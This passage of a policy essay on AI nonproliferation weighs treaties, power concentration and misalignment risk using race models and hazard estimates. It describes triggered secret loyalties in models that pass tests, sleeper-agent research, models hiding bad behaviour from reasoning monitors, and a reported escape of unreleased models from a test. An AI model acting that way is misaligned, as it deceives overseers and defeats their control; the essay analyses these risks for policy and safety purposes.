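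Senate approval would not guarantee that the United States stayed in an AI treaty. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, so a treaty starts with support from both parties. But the Senate also approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties, and presidents withdrew from both after giving six months' notice. An AI agreement would last longer if American companies and both parties in Congress came to depend on it, for example because it also protected the companies from Chinese competition.

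Countries outside an agreement can also undermine it. The INF Treaty bound Washington and Moscow but not China, which built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. American officials cited those missiles, along with Russia's cheating, as a reason to leave. A deal between the United States and China would come under similar pressure if a developer in a third country began to catch up.

The START treaties lasted because both sides had forces of similar size and could check each other's numbers. A country that is behind has less reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Trump wants China in a new nuclear treaty. But China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.

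Beijing could object to some AI limits for the same reason. A freeze on chips would lock in the large American advantage. A shared ceiling on what models can do, as in Plan A, would treat the two countries more equally, so it would probably be easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

Current diplomacy gives little reason to expect Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement or stay in one. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, they declared that nuclear war must never be fought but announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Even the trade truce between Washington and Beijing runs only until January 10, 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

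A failed AI agreement could also be more dangerous than a failed missile treaty. Building and deploying new missiles in large numbers takes years, so the other country has time to respond. A country that left an AI agreement could start a forbidden training run the same day, in data centres it already had. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would require a departing country to disable its largest clusters during its 12 months' notice. But Russia suspended the last START treaty without giving notice, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. A government that wanted to keep its chips could do the same.

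## Who gains power when AI is restricted?

When AI is restricted, someone must decide who may have it. A regulator decides under a licensing law, the exporting government under export controls, and the leading members under a treaty. A decision that keeps a dangerous model from a terrorist can also leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has.

How much a monopoly on AI matters depends on how capable AI becomes. A company with a monopoly on today's chatbots would get rich, but if AI could do the work of soldiers, hackers and officials, whoever had sole control of it might be able to take over a country.

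### From control of AI to control of a state

People who seize power by force usually need a lot of help. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make such help unnecessary.

People who already hold office have the simplest route to more power. A president or general could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement might look like a way to save money, but together they would remove the people who could refuse an illegal order.

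The chief executive of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its model. The model would behave normally in tests but serve the chief executive when it received a signal. If the army later used that model to run its drones, the chief executive could take control of them. A model that helped to train its successor could also pass the loyalty on. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models with hidden behaviours that appeared only after a trigger, and standard safety training did not remove those behaviours.

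A small group could also use exclusive access to the best AI to break into military computers, design weapons and plan a takeover. The group would need neither robots nor a government post, so this kind of takeover may become possible first. If 1,000 chips can run about 3,700 AI agents, as in the North Korean example, a tenth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 630,000. The strongest models would need more chips for each agent, but a few executives could still direct more agents than most armies have soldiers.

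None of these routes requires misaligned AI, since a plotter wants a system that follows orders. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would therefore have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

### Fewer companies, and models the public never sees

Critics of licensing point out that rules on companies can reduce competition. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.25% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but half at one with $100 million. However, few small companies could afford to compete at the frontier anyway. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle above $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

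A ban on new open-weight models would probably make power more concentrated. Everyone who wanted the best AI would have to rent it from a few companies, which could read their questions and close their accounts.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries much less about domestic licensing than about international restrictions. An AI regulator would not need to own the models it approved, just as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft without building any. Companies could keep competing and keep their methods secret from one another. A regulator with no models of its own would have none to use in a coup, but it could still favour companies friendly to the government.

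Rules that apply only at release create a different problem, because they let companies use their strongest models in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An unreleased version of Claude had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years.

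Some people want companies to keep such models internal and offer outsiders only products based on them, such as tools for science or business. This would keep the models from terrorists, but it would create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. The public also might not know what the models could do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

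A law that covered internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would, could at least let government evaluators see what models the companies had. Sharing them more widely would go further, but releasing them to everyone would defeat the purpose of nonproliferation. A company could instead give access to several groups that have reasons to watch one another, such as Congress, the courts, outside safety researchers and competing developers.

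### One or two governments over the rest

Export controls aim to keep one group of countries ahead. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They point out that whoever controlled that AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Achieving this superiority to protect democracy abroad could therefore make a coup in the United States much more likely. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses military dominance from AI to restrain everyone else.

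Joint denial and a slowdown agreement would divide that power between Washington and Beijing. Each could check the other, but smaller countries would depend on both. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give both governments vetoes over its main decisions. In 2025, according to Brookings, the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and later reversed the requirement. A country whose hospitals and banks relied on imported AI would be exposed to similar policy changes.

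Carlsmith explains why a neutral international regulator would be hard to create. Suppose an American company had to reveal its training methods to prove that its next model was safe. A domestic regulator could keep those methods from competitors, but an international one would employ people from China, or people who might secretly work for China, so the US government would expect the methods to leak. The two governments might respond by sharing all their research or merging their AI projects. A merger would end the race between them but leave no independent project to compare with the merged one.

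Plan A avoids a merger by making companies publish their methods. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that if these researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. Keeping research from the public would make misuse by terrorists less likely, but the two most powerful governments would be harder to monitor.

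A balance of power between the United States and China would not protect their citizens from their own governments. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A ignores the possibility that AI will further concentrate power in China's Party-state.

### Enforcement powers with other uses

Every form of nonproliferation needs some enforcement, and a slowdown agreement needs the most. Plan A would eventually install software in data centres that lets either China or the United States halt the work there. A government could also use this software in a trade dispute, or to shut down an opposition party's AI services. MIRI's treaty would let officials interview researchers and track where they work, which could also help a government find and punish its critics.

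Policing research is more intrusive than policing chips, because people can develop a new training method without a large building or unusual equipment. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing such research would require surveillance much scarier than the controls on compute.

Even chip inspections could expose private information, because the data passing through an AI data centre includes customers' questions and documents. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, does not need to know what customers do with the electricity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's monitoring equipment would make it technically easy for a government to read almost anything people do with AI.

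Plan A would let some consumer services delete questions and answers immediately, up to a total of 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It would allow up to 100 million more with partial privacy protection, and up to 100 billion with none. If the world reached all three limits, only about one in a million H100-equivalents would have full protection. One of the plan's authors replied to this critique that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance could be even worse in an unrestricted race. Raising the limits would therefore make sense, but neither government would have much reason to insist on it.

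### When chip rules would reach ordinary computers

Most chip controls would not affect phones or laptops. Plan A's chip rules would apply to factories, large buyers and data centres, and people would not need a licence to own a computer. Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and admit inspectors.

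Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips because they have less memory and exchange data more slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Even with AI chips, the largest successful training run spread across different locations had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale by July 2026.

That could change if factories made many more consumer devices. Under Plan A, governments would consider new measures if production were on course to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. An economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner. Governments might then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require new phone and laptop chips that cannot train AI.

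Better training methods could have the same effect. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, the 5–10% share would shrink to about 0.6–1.1% in two years. A long halt at a fixed level of ability would therefore be more likely to extend to ordinary computers than a policy aimed only at the frontier.

### What an unrestricted race might do to power

Power could become concentrated even if AI is left unrestricted. Astral Codex Ten expects that if people keep control of AI, an AI race would usually end with one dominant company. That company might earn most of the money that now goes to workers, and its government would eventually want a share of the power. The two could merge gradually, the government could seize the company, or the company could overthrow the government.

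The AI race already has few competitors, and secrecy would make it harder to hold the winner to account. A slowdown could give legislatures and courts time to decide who may command military AI and how to share the profits from AI. Carlsmith accepts this argument but warns that restraint could also let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones. How well a slowdown protects freedom therefore depends on who takes part and how they use the time.

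Weak controls now could also lead to harsher ones later. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If somebody used an open model to cause a pandemic, frightened legislators might accept searches of homes and computers that they would reject today. Modest restrictions that prevented such an attack could therefore protect liberty. But a government could use the threat of a future crackdown to justify almost any power it wanted now.

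### The argument from weapons nobody can stop

Some people think that AI nonproliferation requires a great concentration of power, and that this would be acceptable. Their argument depends on offence-dominant weapons, which are much cheaper to use than to defend against. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will let small groups make weapons that could kill a large part of humanity.
2. Defenders will be unable to stop at least one of these weapons.
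3. Only an authority much stronger than everyone else can keep AI with these abilities out of dangerous hands.
4. People could still live well under such an authority.

AI models already help with some steps in making known pathogens, but nobody has shown that a small group could use AI to make a weapon that threatened most of humanity. More capable AI and laboratory robots could make up for an attacker's lack of laboratory skill, so the first premise is plausible but unproven.

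The argument that some weapon could be unstoppable is stronger for biology than for computing. Attackers could release two pathogens at once, while defenders would have to prepare for many. Mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Before an attack, defenders can screen DNA orders and limit research into mirror bacteria. But good defences against most weapons would not refute the argument, because it requires only one weapon that gets past all of them.

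The claim that only a dominant authority can control access is weaker. Several countries can enforce a rule together, as they do with nuclear materials, and a regulator does not have to own the technology it controls. Cooperation might fail if any laptop could run the dangerous model, but a dominant authority would also struggle, because it would have to search homes around the world or control the AI well enough that no copy could help with a weapon.

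Optimists about life under such an authority point out that advanced AI could produce so much wealth that even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a comfortable life with a tiny share of what they owned. If a few of the rulers cared about the public and had powerful weapons of their own, they could also deter the others from harming people.

But wealth does not make rulers generous. North Korea maintained a huge army during the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of its people. A ruler with loyal AI would not need the public's work or consent, and people could not easily remove a ruler who became cruel. Comfort is also a poor substitute for the right to choose a government. The argument supports strict controls on the most dangerous abilities but does not justify giving one small group control of AI in general.

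### Safeguards against abuse

Existing proposals contain some protections, but none contains them all.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access to models | One group having abilities that nobody else can use or examine | More people could misuse or steal the models | *AI-Enabled Coups*; Plan A; MIRI's treaty for existing models |
| Several licensed developers | Dependence on one company | Companies could race or work together against the public | Plan A; the US bills allow it but guarantee no minimum number |
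| Mutual inspection | One government secretly breaking the rules | Inspectors could also spy | MIRI's treaty and Plan A |
| Limits on emergency powers | Officials keeping powers they took in a crisis | Delays could be dangerous in a real emergency | MIRI's treaty, whose emergency changes lapse unless the council approves them |
| Seats for smaller states | The two leaders ignoring everyone else | Seats mean little if the leaders have vetoes | MIRI's treaty could add council members; Plan A gives other countries little say |
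| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent | A safety limit could end too early | Carlsmith recommends them; neither MIRI's treaty nor Plan A has a fixed one |

Plan A does the most to keep several developers in business. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results, so no single global regulator would control them all. However, Astral Codex Ten warns that a government could adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models without its requirement to publish research.

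A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks that for any plan to spread power, except a halt, the governments in charge would always prefer a similar plan that leaves more power with them. This is too strong, because voters, courts and legislatures sometimes force governments to accept limits. But it helps explain which safeguards would last. Washington and Beijing would each want to keep inspecting the other, but neither would gain much from protecting people's privacy or giving countries such as Brazil a vote.

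Smaller states might get more influence from having their own AI than from seats on a council. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that they pool their chips and researchers to build competitive models. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Money is a bigger obstacle than talent. Brookings thinks no coalition of these countries could come close to matching American spending. Another frontier developer would also make nonproliferation harder to enforce.

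Expiry dates work only if legislators let powers lapse. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. For AI, it would be safer to put expiry dates on particular powers, such as searches or secret bans, than on the limits that prevent dangerous training runs.

The ratings below are rough judgements of how each form of nonproliferation compares with an unrestricted race, assuming governments carry out each policy much as its supporters intend.

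| Form | Concentration of power within states | Concentration of power between states |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on companies | **Slightly higher** if they cover only releases, because companies can keep their best models private; **lower** if independent evaluators also check internal use | **Little change**, because the rules do not bind foreign developers |
| One bloc's export controls | **Slightly higher**, because officials choose who may buy chips and a large lead would strengthen whoever controls the best AI | **Much higher**, because the aim is to keep one group of countries ahead |
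| Joint US–China denial | **Slightly higher**, because governments could use customer checks and shared intelligence against critics | **Higher**, because the two leaders stay free to advance; less so if the rule covers only terrorists and North Korea |
| MIRI's halt | **Mixed**, because nobody gets a superintelligence, but governments gain strong powers over research | **Mixed**, because neither leader can pull ahead through AI, but both can veto decisions and use force against outsiders |
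| Plan A | **Lower** if companies publish their research and privacy rules hold; **higher** if governments drop those parts | **Lower between the two leaders**, who advance together; other countries gain access to AI but remain dependent on them |

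## Does restriction lower the risk of misaligned AI?

Dividing power over AI does little good if the AI escapes everyone's control, and developers still cannot reliably prevent that. In July 2026 OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, many people grew far more alarmed as the details emerged.

Training can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad behaviour. If training penalises a model for mentioning such behaviour in its reasoning, the model may stop mentioning it but keep doing it. Many AI companies say they intend to limit training pressure on this reasoning, but Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in Planned Obsolescence that several have reported training on it by accident.

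### How restriction could help

Most directly, restriction would give researchers more time to study each generation of AI before developers built the next. Carlsmith points out that human alignment researchers are few and slow, so he hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment research, but those systems would need time too. Katzke and Futerman argue that countries racing to superintelligence would shift effort from controlling AI to making it more capable, and might choose faster but more dangerous designs.

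Restriction could also leave fewer developers in a position to make a fatal mistake. Suppose each has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses control is 41% with five developers (1 − 0.9⁵) and 19% with two. In practice developers use similar methods and could all miss the same problem, so removing competitors would probably help less than this.

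If outsiders could see a company's research, they might notice dangers that its own staff had missed or ignored. At present they see very little. Cotra recently ran a METR project on the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. METR had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Company lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss them, because the companies could still redact what they had shared. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints and having to ask the owner whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

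Under Plan A's research transparency, almost anyone could read a company's training code and repeat its experiments. Researchers at competing companies would be especially useful inspectors, because they have the expertise and a reason to report violations. If governments banned a dangerous practice, they could check the research to see whether anyone still used it. But companies would lose valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which would make it harder to know whether an AI system deserved trust.

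### Why competitors take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does.

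A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h measures hostility. When h is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled any of them is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × h, so the team gains ε × s × h / μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

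s × h / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (h × n)

Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and h is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own skill | 33.3% | 66.7% |
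| Every team's skill | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowledge raises the risk because it lets teams tell when cutting corners is to their advantage. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak. If teams also know their rivals' skill, the leader takes risks when a rival is close behind. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own. A larger field then makes it more likely that a skilled and careful team will win. With μ at 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

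Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state with score k₁ beats a rival with score k₂ with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

Here m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

Luck changes how knowledge of a rival's progress affects risk. If small leads count for little, states that can see each other's progress take fewer risks than states that know only their own. Seeing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous only when small leads are decisive (m above about 6 in one example).

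The Cold War suggests that information about a rival can either prevent a race or speed one up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest in space, the United States sped up its own satellite programme.

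A small lead in AI may well be decisive, because a developer slightly ahead could use its AI to speed up its own research. So if the United States and China revealed their progress while still racing, the race might become more dangerous. Under Plan A they would also see each other's safety measures and could agree to ban whatever alarmed them. Neither race model includes such agreements, so their results on the dangers of openness apply more to an unrestricted race than to Plan A.

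### Keeping a dangerous model and training a stronger one

Gan follows the risk month by month, from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The risk has two parts. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use, so it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model that may behave unexpectedly, so it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both. Pausing training stops step hazard, but state hazard continues for as long as people use the model.

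At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is about 40% under a safety regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses both percentages as inputs, and both are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the results are not evidence that either is right.

If H is the total hazard, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% chance means H is about 1.386. Gan represents the safety regime as an initial 12-month pause during which safety research continues. According to a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), what researchers learn in those 12 months multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which lowers the total to 0.493. Using the existing model for another year adds about 0.02, which brings the total to 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

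A late pause would be much more dangerous. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the period, and half of it is state hazard. If a company stopped training for one month at the end but kept using its model, these figures imply a 44% chance of catastrophe during that month.

This favours pausing early, but it assumes that a month of safety research is equally useful at any time. If researchers need to study stronger models to learn how they misbehave, slowing down later could help more. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends moving slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work has the most effect.

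### When the leader slows and a follower does not

Gan then adds a second country that is six months behind, keeps racing, and learns about safety half as fast. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under different policies in the leading country. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Global risk | Part from the leader | Part from the follower |
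|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67 | 13 |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19 | 10 |
| Gives 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 11 | 31 |
| Gives 0.85% to capability research and 25% to safety | 67% | 4 | 64 |
| Makes researchers use models from several months earlier | 87% | 51 | 36 |
| Slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 |

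The last two policies mainly slow the leading country late in the period, when it already has very dangerous models. The leader then spends longer with those models while the follower builds its own. A regulator who considered only the leader would still find both policies sensible, because without a follower, the rule about older models would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 68%, and the ceiling would lower it to 65%. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research is a very mild version of the rule about older models.

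These figures depend on the very optimistic assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower's programme continues, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the global risk only from 99% to 94%. The risk after such a pause would be 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, and 47% if it learned at its own slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A country that slows down therefore has a strong reason to share its safety methods with its rival, as long as they do not also help the rival build stronger AI.

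### How restriction could raise the risk

A ban might drive development into secrecy. Carlsmith warns that if governments cannot verify a ban on AI research, each may continue its own because it expects the other to. A secret project cannot ask outside scientists to check its work, and its leaders may overestimate their rivals. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to allow time for more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason the government put speed ahead of safety.

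Restriction could also hand the lead to less careful developers. A company that drops out of the race no longer adds to the danger and could still do safety research for everyone, but the companies that stay in remain dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes dropping out from "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down only as far as it can without falling behind. This keeps a careful developer in front, but it can slow down only until its lead is used up.

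Another danger is the one that Davidson calls "dry tinder", a race that resumes with far more chips than before. In Gan's scenario, potential research speed doubles every year as chips accumulate. After a pause of d months, the leader would need this long to go from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists:

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / 2^(d/12)) months

Without a pause, that takes 18 months. It takes 6.5 months after a two-year pause, 3.6 months after a three-year pause, and about one month after a five-year pause.

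Gan nevertheless estimates that a three-year pause by both countries would lower the global risk to 2.3%. In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not how quickly. People who worry about a sudden jump fear that researchers would have no time to test one AI system before the next arrived. Gan's model leaves out this danger, so 2.3% is probably too low for a pause followed by a full-speed race.

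Besides limiting the supply of chips, governments could keep restrictions in place after training resumed. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause followed by a return to the old race. He would have developers show that each new model was safe enough before they trained it, so that extra chips alone would not let them leap ahead. This answers the objection only while the agreement survives, because a country that left it could use all its chips at once.

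Waiting until the danger is obvious could also leave governments unable to act. *The Closing Window* warns that better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could make later restraint much harder or impossible. Carlsmith wants governments to "build the brakes" now, even if they do not use them yet.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Even a perfectly enforced delay would leave people dying from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower end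 applies to people who care mainly about future generations.

By this reasoning, how fast the risk falls matters more than how large it is. If the risk were 50% and researchers were making no progress, waiting would achieve nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only people alive today, concluded that a slowdown should usually last a few years at most, even if the initial risk was 99%. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight and thinks that a slowdown of several years, and perhaps more, would be worthwhile.

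Gan's estimates for a pause by both countries illustrate how the benefit of each additional year could shrink. The first year lowers the global risk from 80% to 27%, the second to 7%, the third to 2.3% and the fourth to 1.5%. The final reduction of 0.8 percentage points easily justifies the fourth year if future generations count, but only barely if we count only people alive now.

How long a pause should last also depends on who is supposed to solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think today's researchers are not clever enough, and would use the time to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects this enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. He would rather use AI systems as alignment researchers, which could be much faster but requires trusting those systems.

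### What each form would do about misalignment

Denying AI chips only to rogue states would help least, because the systems most likely to escape human control are at American and Chinese companies. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% at the leading developers and 0.5% in North Korea. Eliminating the North Korean risk would lower the total from 20.4% to 20%. Denying chips to rogue states together could still help the United States and China prepare for a slowdown, because it would keep more of the world's chips where the two governments could monitor them.

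Export controls on China would also do little to lower the risk if American companies keep racing. In Gan's scenario, removing the follower would lower the risk only from 80% to 75%. Controls help more if the leader uses the extra time to slow down. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would let the leader pause for 13.5 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, and lower the global risk from 29% to 24%. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's methods would allow a pause of 15.2 months and lower the risk to 18%.

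A wider lead could also make the follower more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile country that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier research finding that a larger gap between bitter rivals can increase the danger. Tighter controls could therefore backfire if they convinced Beijing that it was about to lose everything.

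A country's rules on companies apply to the developers there that are most likely to build a misaligned superintelligence. The rules would have to cover internal testing as well as public releases to reduce the risk of escapes like the one in July. Common standards would also reduce the competitive pressure on American companies to cut corners. Gan's results suggest the rules should start early and guarantee resources for safety research. A rule that slowed companies only after they had built very dangerous models could do more harm than good if China kept racing.

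A slowdown agreement could achieve much more because it would restrain both countries. In an example from Carlsmith, a country faces a 60% chance of human extinction if its rival builds superintelligence first, 50% if the country itself does, and 10% if neither rushes.

MIRI's halt would begin while today's models are still relatively safe to keep, and its limits on chips and research would make any jump in capabilities smaller if the halt ended. But its ban on large training runs might hold back some of the research the halt is meant to allow time for, because it would be harder to study how misalignment develops in stronger models. The loss would be small if MIRI is right that such research will not work with present methods, but large if Carlsmith is right to rely on it.

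Plan A would let researchers study stronger models as developers built them, and its openness would help outsiders find mistakes. However, it would then keep AI at the level of top human experts for five years, when state hazard is high. If Gan's figures are carried forward, five years at that level after only 18 months of safety research would almost certainly end in catastrophe. After six years of research, from 2029 to 2035, the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. That calculation assumes that each year of research removes 64% of the remaining hazard, so the risk would be much higher if the hardest problems were left until last.
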